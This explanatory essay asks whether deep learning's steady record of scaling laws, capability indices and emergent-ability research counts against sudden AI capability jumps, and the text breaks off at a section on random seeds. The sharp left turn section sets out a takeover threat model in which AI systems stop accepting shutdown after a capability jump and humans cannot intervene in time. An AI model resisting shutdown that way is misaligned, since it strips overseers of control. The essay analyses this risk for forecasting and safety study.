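# Does deep learning's record count strongly against sudden jumps in AI capability?

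## What would count as a sharp capability jump, and why do some people expect one?

Deep learning, the method behind almost all current artificial intelligence, trains large neural networks to learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Since 2008, researchers and writers on AI risk have argued about how *takeoff* will happen, meaning the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some expect it to include a *capability jump*, a rise in AI abilities over a short time that is far larger than the earlier trend would predict. Others think the history of deep learning, with its steady gains from more data and bigger computers, makes such a jump unlikely. How people should prepare depends on which view is right. A gradual rise leaves time to test somewhat weaker systems, notice failures and involve governments. After a sudden jump, developers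 would have to rely on whatever methods they already had for improving *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend.

### Training, loss and updating a probability

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. To train a language model, a developer feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A formula, usually the negative logarithm, turns the probability of the token that really came next into a penalty. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, 0.5 gives 0.7, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The average penalty over many tokens is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts its data. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change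 to each parameter would lower the loss. It moves every parameter a tiny step that way, then repeats the process with fresh text an enormous number of times.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a network with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. In later stages, developers reward the model for good answers or finished tasks instead of for predicting text, but they still train it through much the same small, repeated corrections.

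A slightly lower loss may bring nothing that a user would notice, or it may come with a new skill. Nothing in the training procedure determines how much ability changes for a given drop in loss, and much of the disagreement about jumps is about how the two are related.

Whether deep learning's record counts "strongly" against a jump is a question about how far to move a probability. The rule, Bayes' theorem in its odds form, is

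$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{Bayes factor}$$

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable an observation is on one hypothesis than on another. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone gives a future jump even odds, 1 to 1, and then sees ten years of smooth progress. If such a decade had a 90% chance with no jump ahead and a 45% chance with one, the Bayes factor is 2 against the jump. The odds become 1 to 2, and the probability falls from 50% to 33%. If smooth progress was nearly as likely with a jump ahead, at 81%, the factor is only about 1.1, and the probability falls to 47%. The two camps have seen the same decade, and much of their disagreement is over whether the chance of such smooth progress before a jump is closer to 45% or 81%.

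### Four different claims

People who say that AI will "jump" may mean any of four things, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

The most modest claim is that a new system does much better on one measured task than its predecessors' trend predicted. This has already happened. In a September 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It broke the trend in Go-playing even though, in his view, it contained very little new technology. However, a jump in one game is only weak evidence about other abilities.

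A jump in general capability is far bigger, because it happens across many domains at about the same time. A system that was mediocre at physics, programming and persuasion would suddenly become expert at all three.

Takeoff can also be short in calendar time and yet continuous. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, which sort takeoffs purely by duration: slow takeoffs take decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. These categories don't specify whether there are intermediate steps. In his essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year but can be measured only vaguely. Somebody publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, and all of society changes the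 year it goes from 66 to 200, although the rate of progress is the same in both years. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to give the calendar measure firmer endpoints by asking how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

The most specific claim is *FOOM*, or hard takeoff, in which one system improves itself from unimpressive to overwhelmingly capable within days to months. The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* opens with Yudkowsky's own definition, which gives a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting system would be far smarter than anything else and could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. The gains would also be *local*, meaning that they stay inside one project. FOOM therefore requires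 both a general capability jump and a short takeoff, though a short takeoff could happen without FOOM or a general capability jump.

### A test for slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the word "slow" something checkable in a blog post, "Takeoff Speeds", on 24 February 2018. On his definition takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on.)

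World output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If growth in successive years were 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and then 100%, output would multiply by 2.4 in the four years before the one-year doubling, so takeoff would be slow. If growth were instead 3%, 3%, 5%, 8% and then 100%, output would rise by only a fifth before the final year, and takeoff would be fast. Even a slow takeoff by this test would be faster than any growth in economic history.

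AI Impacts, a research group that collects precedents for questions about AI, searched estimates of gross world product going back well before 10,000 BC for earlier exceptions to the pattern. It found one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years without first having doubled over 4,000, and probably another in the 6,000 years before that, around the beginning of farming. Data for periods this early are sparse, so neither exception is well established. The industrial revolution was not an exception. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first in about five thousand years.

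Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of world output would come first, but partly for reasons unrelated to how smoothly AI improves. He expects output to stay near its trend until the world ends abruptly, because regulators and slow institutions will keep intermediate AI from having much effect. For example, if trials and approvals take up nearly all the time between designing a vaccine and injecting it, people will get the vaccine almost no sooner when an AI designs it in an hour instead of a day. AI could therefore improve steadily without economic growth speeding up.

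Another problem, noted in the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, is that AI may improve for years while it makes up a tiny share of the economy, and total output then hardly moves until AI is close to transformative. How much this matters depends on the growth rate. A commenter on the post considered a case where AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from 2 to 4 times human output. In the four years before that, AI output grows from about 1% to 100% of human output, which nearly doubles the total. Ordinary growth in human output completes that doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

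Now suppose AI output grows tenfold a year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Over the previous four years, the total has risen by only that eighth plus ordinary growth, far less than a doubling, so takeoff counts as fast. Yet AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases. Christiano's test measures how fast output grows, so a fast result would not by itself show that anything had jumped. World output has not yet doubled in four years or in one, so the test has no result yet.

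### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, described the *sharp left turn*, which has become the most discussed recent version of the jump. He guesses that at some point a team will get an AI that "starts generalizing sufficiently well, sufficiently far outside of its training distribution" to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, until it more or less singlehandedly threatens the world. In his scenario, the AI's alignment proves shallow at the same time and fails to generalise along with its capabilities.

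Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games to let certain characters remove them from play, and trains them to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. After a sharp jump in capability, the systems still reason accurately, but the training to accept shutdown no longer works. Soares compares general competence to a well that a system slides into if developers push it far enough, because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, and those lessons share a simple logical structure. He thinks no similarly strong well draws the system's goals towards the ones its developers wanted. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but once people could reason about it, they invented condoms.

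Soares has in mind a change like the difference between chimpanzees and humans, rather than AI improving itself. Self-improvement could produce such a jump, but humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

Vika Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, broke the scenario into separate claims:

- Capabilities generalise far, to many domains for which nobody trained the system. Two optional additions make this stronger: that the different capabilities generalise all at the same time, and that they do so in a discrete transition instead of continuously.
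- Alignment techniques that worked before the transition fail during it.
- Humans cannot step in, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and make no progress in time.

Deep learning's smooth record bears most directly on whether the transition would be discrete, but the danger doesn't require a discrete transition. A system could generalise dangerously far over three years of visible, continuous progress, and its alignment could still fail.

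Krakovna and colleagues propose that a discrete jump could come from an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources that something new could suddenly put to work. A system might improve steadily at many skills but lack one that it needs to make use of the others. Once it gains that skill, the others all become useful at once. One of their candidates for the missing skill is situational awareness, where a model comes to understand its own place in the world and how its training works, and can plan with knowledge it already had. They do not estimate how likely such a jump is.

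An AI's good answers to moral questions before the sharp left turn would not reassure Soares, who thinks most of the advance evidence about the nature of the problem is already in. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, but he does not name the thresholds. In the earlier arithmetic, someone with his view puts the chance of a smooth decade before the jump closer to 81% than to 45%. Smooth progress is then only weak evidence against the hypothesis, and it can hardly count in its favour either.

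### How the expectation arose

The idea of a jump is older than modern deep learning. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. They held a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and MIRI published the material in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolution, in which many inventions would build on one another and the whole economy would speed up together. Yudkowsky thought algorithms mattered much more than computing power, so a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. In 2018 Christiano published a post with new arguments for the gradualist side. Yudkowsky went through it line by line in a live commentary on 14 September 2021, which turned into a conversation between the two. Soares described the sharp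 left turn in 2022.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. He also argues that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast. Yudkowsky accepts the first claim in some sense but disputes the second. He argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of its speed. An almost-critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one by about an hour. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

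These examples show that the second step does not always hold. They don't show how often it fails, particularly in a field where many well-funded teams are competing to sell the slightly worse version. Aviation was not such a field in 1903, when few people were trying to build aeroplanes. Yudkowsky has two further reasons to expect a break, the human lead over chimpanzees and the prospect of AI that improves AI.

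How strongly the record counts against the older writing depends on what that writing predicted, which people still dispute. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one participant recalls talk of a "seed AI" that improves itself within days or months before anything comparable exists, and notes that people now describe this as something their model merely did not rule out. Another recommends Yudkowsky's 2008 paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which they read as openly ambivalent about speed and as stressing the need to cope with the fastest plausible case. Both have a point. The paper may well be ambivalent, but Yudkowsky made a prediction in his debate with Hanson when he wrote that "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability". He predicted this only for "at some point", so nothing that has happened so far can strictly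 refute it.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slight edge overall on the debate's smaller predictions, which are easier to check. Yudkowsky was right that AI was well on its way while brain emulation remained distant; Hanson had thought emulation marginally more likely to come first. But Hanson did better on the importance of computing power and on how easily one AI project can use another's improvements. Both factors make it harder for one project to get far ahead of everyone else.

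### Skeptics and proponents

The *skeptics* are those who think deep learning's record is strong evidence against sharp capability jumps. Besides Christiano and Hanson, they include Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, machine-learning researchers who argue from how neural networks learn, and Matthew Barnett, a forecaster of AI progress who has long defended continuous takeoff. Many of them nevertheless expect AI to bring enormous change within years. Christiano argues that a "slow" takeoff means AI transforms the world *sooner*, because weaker systems will have large effects before the strongest arrive. He still gives a fast takeoff a substantial probability.

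*Fast-takeoff proponents* give a sharp jump or a very short takeoff substantial probability even after seeing the same record. Yudkowsky and Soares are the best known. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work more like a human brain, is also in this group, but for a somewhat different reason. He doubts that today's language models will ever reach superintelligence and expects it to come from another kind of algorithm, so he considers the smooth progress of language models weak evidence about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive.

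## How smoothly has deep learning improved?

Skeptics of sudden jumps start from the most regular pattern found in deep learning. When developers train a bigger network on more text, its loss falls along a curve that they can fit to cheap training runs and extend to expensive ones. The pattern has held across many orders of magnitude of training compute and several generations of models, and companies rely on it whenever they spend very large sums on a big run. A sudden leap would have to come from a process that has so far given steady and fairly predictable returns, so skeptics argue that anyone who expects one needs a specific reason.

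Quintin Pope made the same point in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He wrote that progress towards general AI looked "pretty smooth to me (fast, but smooth)", because language models had improved steadily in the nearly three years since OpenAI announced GPT-3. He expected capabilities to rise more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, "though not necessarily more slowly". He did not expect AI systems to go suddenly from a mixture of strengths and weaknesses to being better at everything.

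Pope was describing how progress changes over years, whereas developers fit curves to how it changes with compute. Progress that is smooth as compute increases can still be jerky over time, so smoothness over time and smoothness with compute need separate tests.

### Loss and compute

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

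$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited training. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

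To test their results, Hoffmann and colleagues built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For these values, the formula gives a size term of 0.084, a data term of 0.163 and a loss of about 1.94. Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten takes a hundred times the compute. The two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.81.

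A hundredfold increase in compute therefore halves the part of the loss that scaling can remove, from 0.247 to 0.124, and another hundredfold increase would halve it again. The first increase raises the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token from 14.4% to 16.3%. The improvement is steady but small for so much extra compute, and nothing in the formula could make the loss drop suddenly. The formula also doesn't predict a model's abilities or when progress will happen.

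The formula has held up better than its constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the position and colour of each dot in a published chart. They fitted the same formula to these points and got E = 1.82, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, as one of the lead authors later confirmed.

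With the new constants, the worked example goes from about 1.97 to 1.89 instead of from 1.94 to 1.81. The original figure for the larger model, 1.81, is roughly equal to the new estimate of E, the floor that no amount of scaling can get below. The formula is less sensitive to how parameters are counted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that its constants barely change across three counting methods.

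Fitting a formula to completed training runs is easier than predicting the loss of much larger ones. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula predicts loss less accurately as the compute gap widens between the runs it was fitted to and the runs it predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they found that the curve of lowest loss for each compute budget bends slightly, so projections from very small models differ from those from larger ones.

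Hoffmann and colleagues had also overturned an earlier scaling law. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces that advice to measurements taken early in training, before the models had converged. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla used the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter as many parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher by over seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. DeepMind had found a better way to use the same compute, which the earlier scaling law had not predicted.

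### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI ran the most impressive public test of a scaling law. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company forecast the model's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from that run. It used smaller models, trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, to fit a simpler formula, $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where C is training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The forecast was highly accurate when tested on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data.

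OpenAI then tried to predict GPT-4's ability to write short Python functions that work, as measured by a set of problems called HumanEval. Before training finished, OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's success rate, based on models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most of the others were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

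This is strong evidence that some abilities improve as predictably as loss, but OpenAI's method could not have detected a sudden jump in an ability that small models lack altogether, which is where a surprise would be most likely. Nobody can estimate a very low success rate reliably, so OpenAI included only problems that every model used in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts.

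OpenAI cited a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. The model reads about a bet and has to judge from the odds whether it was a good one, even if the outcome was unlucky. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse at this, so extending the trend would have predicted a still lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the wrong answers. A model can give the right option a steadily higher probability and still fail a question, because the probability of one wrong option has risen even more. Predictable loss therefore doesn't settle whether abilities can emerge suddenly.

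### Progress over time

Smooth returns to compute produce smooth progress over time only if compute grows smoothly and methods change gradually. If developers increase training compute fivefold every year, the hundredfold increase in the worked example takes a little under three years. A project that suddenly obtained a hundred times as much computing power could make the same gain in a single training run, and its result would still lie on the curve. Better methods can also produce a gain sooner by lowering the curve, as Chinchilla did.

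Testing smoothness over time requires a scale that can compare models from different years. A single benchmark is rarely useful for long enough, because scores bunch up near 100% once the leading models can do most of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025 to solve this problem. The index combines at least four benchmark scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. Epoch estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distances between scores are meaningful. For example, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, released a little over five months apart in 2025,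 differ by about 12 points.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Thirteen models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and all of them were within about two points of a straight line, which is less than two months of progress. This is remarkably regular for the products of three competing companies, even though a line fitted to those models is bound to pass close to them. It is probably the best evidence for Pope's description, and most of it appeared after he wrote.

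The newest scores fit the trend less well. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two days later, Epoch's newsletter reported scores of 174 for Fable 5.2 and 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line gives about 168 for 9 November, and its 90% prediction interval for the next record ends at roughly 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it, and at the upper edge of the interval.

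Claude Fable 5 had scored about 162 on 9 June, so the record rose by nearly 12 points in five months, twice the pace of the trend. But five months is a short period, and this could be the start of a faster trend or just two unusually good models in a row. Epoch also recalculates the whole index as new results come in, which can move older scores by a few points, so the November scores and the September line may not be on quite the same scale.

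METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's *time horizon*. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When it revised its tests in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for models released since 2023. The time horizon grows just over threefold in a year at the first rate and about sevenfold at the second.

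### Has the trend bent upward?

AI progress has probably accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on each of four measures and checked how well they predicted later models' scores. The measures were Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, a single straight line did worse than two separate ones, one for older models and one for *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The reasoning models began with a one-off improvement and then progressed two to three times as fast as the older models.

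In Epoch's September data, the initial step was nearly five points. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the older line at 132.6. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of six points a year. The best model without this kind of reasoning, GPT-4.5, did not overtake o1-mini until February 2025.

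The estimated date and size of the bend depend on the method of analysis. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with progress rising from about 8 points a year to 15. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, less than the later estimate of two to three times. Developers made several changes within a few months of one another, including using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and letting models use more computing power while answering. Epoch also found that several steadily accelerating curves fit almost as well as two straight lines, so the data don't yet show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

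The acceleration may not be general either, since WeirdML showed no sign of it. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch cautions that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration reliably. The three measures on which progress did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

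Extending the older trend line to November 2026 gives a predicted score of about 146. The actual record was 28 points higher, equal to more than four years of progress at the old rate. That is a very large forecasting error, but the gap opened over two years, through a long series of models that people could use and test. The biggest step between successive record-holders in Epoch's figures was the 6.6 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1-mini twelve weeks later, a year's progress in a quarter of the time. This might count as a small capability jump, at least in the areas that the index covers best, but FOOM would require decades of progress in weeks.

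The bend therefore weakens long-range extrapolation more than it weakens the skeptics' view of takeoff, because Christiano's slow takeoff is itself a curve that keeps getting steeper. However, the old line fitted well until the reasoning models arrived, and its smoothness gave no sign that the pace was about to double. The present line's good fit is no better evidence against another change, or a larger one.

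### Does smoothness depend on the axis?

A critic could object that the straight lines depend partly on how people draw the graphs. METR's trend is straight only on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same distance. If a time horizon of one hour doubles every four months, it reaches 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two, which curves sharply upward on an ordinary axis. Epoch's index has no natural unit. On an earlier version of the scale, Epoch AI gave the yearly improvement as 0.6 units, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

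Whether a result looks like a jump sometimes depends on how it is measured. On a simulated American bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored 213 points out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298, an increase of 40%. Ranked against human candidates, GPT-3.5 was near the 10th percentile and GPT-4 near the 90th, because so many people score between 213 and 298. OpenAI published both the scores and the percentiles, and both are accurate.

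Rescaling an axis can straighten a curve, but it can't add intermediate models or change the order of the scores. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new model set the record on Epoch's index every seven or eight weeks on average. These frequent records are firmer evidence for skeptics of sudden jumps than the straightness of the line, and they matter more to anyone who wants to test somewhat weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

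Averaging is a more serious problem. In the kind of statistical model that Epoch used for its mathematics score, the chance of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve. On a typical question, an AI model succeeds 12% of the time if its ability is two units below the question's difficulty, 50% of the time if the two are equal, and 88% of the time if its ability is two units above. As ability rises steadily, the chance of success on each question goes from nearly zero to nearly certain over a fairly narrow range. With thousands of questions of different difficulty, the average rises smoothly even though many single skills arrive quite abruptly. If 36 skills each appeared overnight, one a month for three years, their average would climb by just under three percentage points a month and look gradual.

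If many skills jumped at once, their average would jump too. The smooth index is therefore good evidence that no large general jump has happened so far, but poor evidence about individual skills. It would also give little warning of the overhang that Krakovna and colleagues describe, because it would barely move until a model gained the one missing skill.

Epoch's index also doesn't mark the level at which a model becomes good enough to do a person's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A later model could meet it after an ordinary rise of a few points on the index.

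## Can abilities appear suddenly while the underlying curves stay smooth?

Fast-takeoff proponents can accept every scaling law and still expect a jump. They care about what models can do, and models could lack an ability for years while loss falls steadily, then gain it once loss passes a level nobody knew about. Research on language models in the early 2020s found many apparent examples.

### Emergent abilities

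An *emergent ability* is one that appears in tests of larger models but not smaller ones, with little warning as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases from published results. For eight tasks, it plots scores against training compute for models from five families. On each task, models scored about as well as random guessing until compute passed some threshold, then scored much higher.

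One task combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, until a 13-billion-parameter model trained with about 2 × 10²² operations did far better. In Google's LaMDA family, the same improvement came at about 10²³ operations. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could lower these thresholds.

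In another case, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times the compute, and it beat chance without the changes they had proposed. GPT-3's developers had not realised that more scale would fix the failure.

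Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six of the emergent tasks. It improved even among small models whose scores were flat, so these models were getting better in a way that their scores did not show. But the loss did not predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is five digits long and earns a point only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the expected score rises from 0.2% to 8% to 59%. On a 100-question test, a model with *p* = 0.3 would usually score zero.

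Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability to produce longer answers seemed to emerge suddenly. When the researchers rescored the same answers by counting the wrong tokens, the improvement became smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

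Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed cases. Over 92% of its hand-labelled emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exactly correct string of text, and the other only when the model ranks the right option first. The researchers also chose scores strict enough to make abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that bigger models perform better but that nothing so far shows that the whole is more than the sum of its parts.

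Jumps on multiple-choice questions are harder to explain away, because the answer is a single choice rather than a string of digits. For these questions, Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities that a model gives to the options, and the jumps in the LaMDA family disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a model's Brier score can improve without any improvement in its ability to answer the questions. For example, if there are four options and each is correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average squared error of 1.5. A model that always puts 25% on each option has half that error, 0.75, although both models ignore the question.

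The same paper reports that on the MMLU exam and a similar Chinese one, even continuous scores start to improve only once the loss falls below a certain level. That is close to what proponents need, a smooth loss curve with a threshold along it. *Agentic Large Language Models*, written in October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many reported jumps came from the scoring, but not that all of them did.

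### A task with fifty steps

Many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A program with one serious bug may be useless, and a proof with one false step is invalid. If all 50 steps of a task must succeed, a model that succeeds at each step with probability 0.90 completes the task 0.5% of the time, while one that succeeds with probability 0.99 completes it about 60% of the time. The table extends the calculation to shorter and longer tasks.

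| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost never |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Skeptics can point out that someone who measured success at each step would have seen it climb, and that ten-step tasks would have become reliable well before 50-step ones. A jump on long tasks should therefore surprise only people who had ignored the short ones. Proponents can reply that customers, attackers and employers want finished tasks, so the effect on the world depends on the success rate in the 50-step column, which goes from 0.5% to 61%. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute depends partly on what a score means for mastering the task, and not just on the score's mathematical form.

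The arithmetic also gives a rough idea of how fast such a change would be. Halving a model's per-step error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR found that this length has recently been doubling in a little over four months. At that pace, the success rate on tasks of any fixed length would rise from 5% to 50% in about nine months, which is fast enough to disrupt a company's plans but far too slow for FOOM.

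However, the calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the whole task. A model that can notice and fix its mistakes will do better than the table predicts, and learning to do so could raise success on long tasks abruptly. A model that lacks one essential skill will do worse. If it succeeds 99% of the time at each of the first 49 steps but only 2% of the time at the last, it completes the task about 1% of the time. Once it learns to do the last step as reliably as the others, its success rate jumps to 61%. Its average success rate per step was already 97% before the jump, so the bottleneck would not have been visible in that average.

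### What grokking looks like from inside

The missing-skill case depends on whether a network can learn something suddenly. *Grokking*, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022, looks like the clearest example. A small network memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones. Then, after much more training on the same examples, it abruptly starts getting the new ones right.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside a one-layer network trained to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 is 7. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly got all of those right, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

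Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network's parameters and found the method it had learned. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles as rotations around a circle, and reads off the result. It does this at five frequencies, and the correct answer is the one where all five agree. The researchers then took copies saved earlier in training and measured how well each did when they kept only those five frequencies, and how much worse each did on the training examples when they removed those frequencies.

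For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the rotation method, but its performance on new pairs barely changed. Training also included *weight decay*, a constant pressure to keep parameters small, and the rotation method needs smaller parameters than a memorised list. From 9,400 passes to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers. The loss on new pairs dropped suddenly only at this stage, after a long and fairly smooth process.

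That supports the skeptics' picture of gradual learning, but it would have given little warning of the jump. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for, and they say they had no way to predict when the change would come. Three years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes the same limit. Researchers typically derive these measures from a finished model and then apply them to earlier stages of its training.

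The long delay in grokking also depends on the set-up. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never grokked, and with enough training data it did about as well on new examples as on those it was trained on. Even then, the loss on both fell sharply partway through training. Grokking shows that smooth internal progress can produce a sudden change in behaviour, but a one-layer network doing clock arithmetic is poor evidence of how often that happens in large models.

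### Runs that differ only in random seed

More recent research suggests that some jumps are real and depend partly on chance. A number called the *random seed* determines the random parameters a network starts training with. Scaling studies usually train only one model at each size because large models are expensive, and this hides how much the results depend on the seed.

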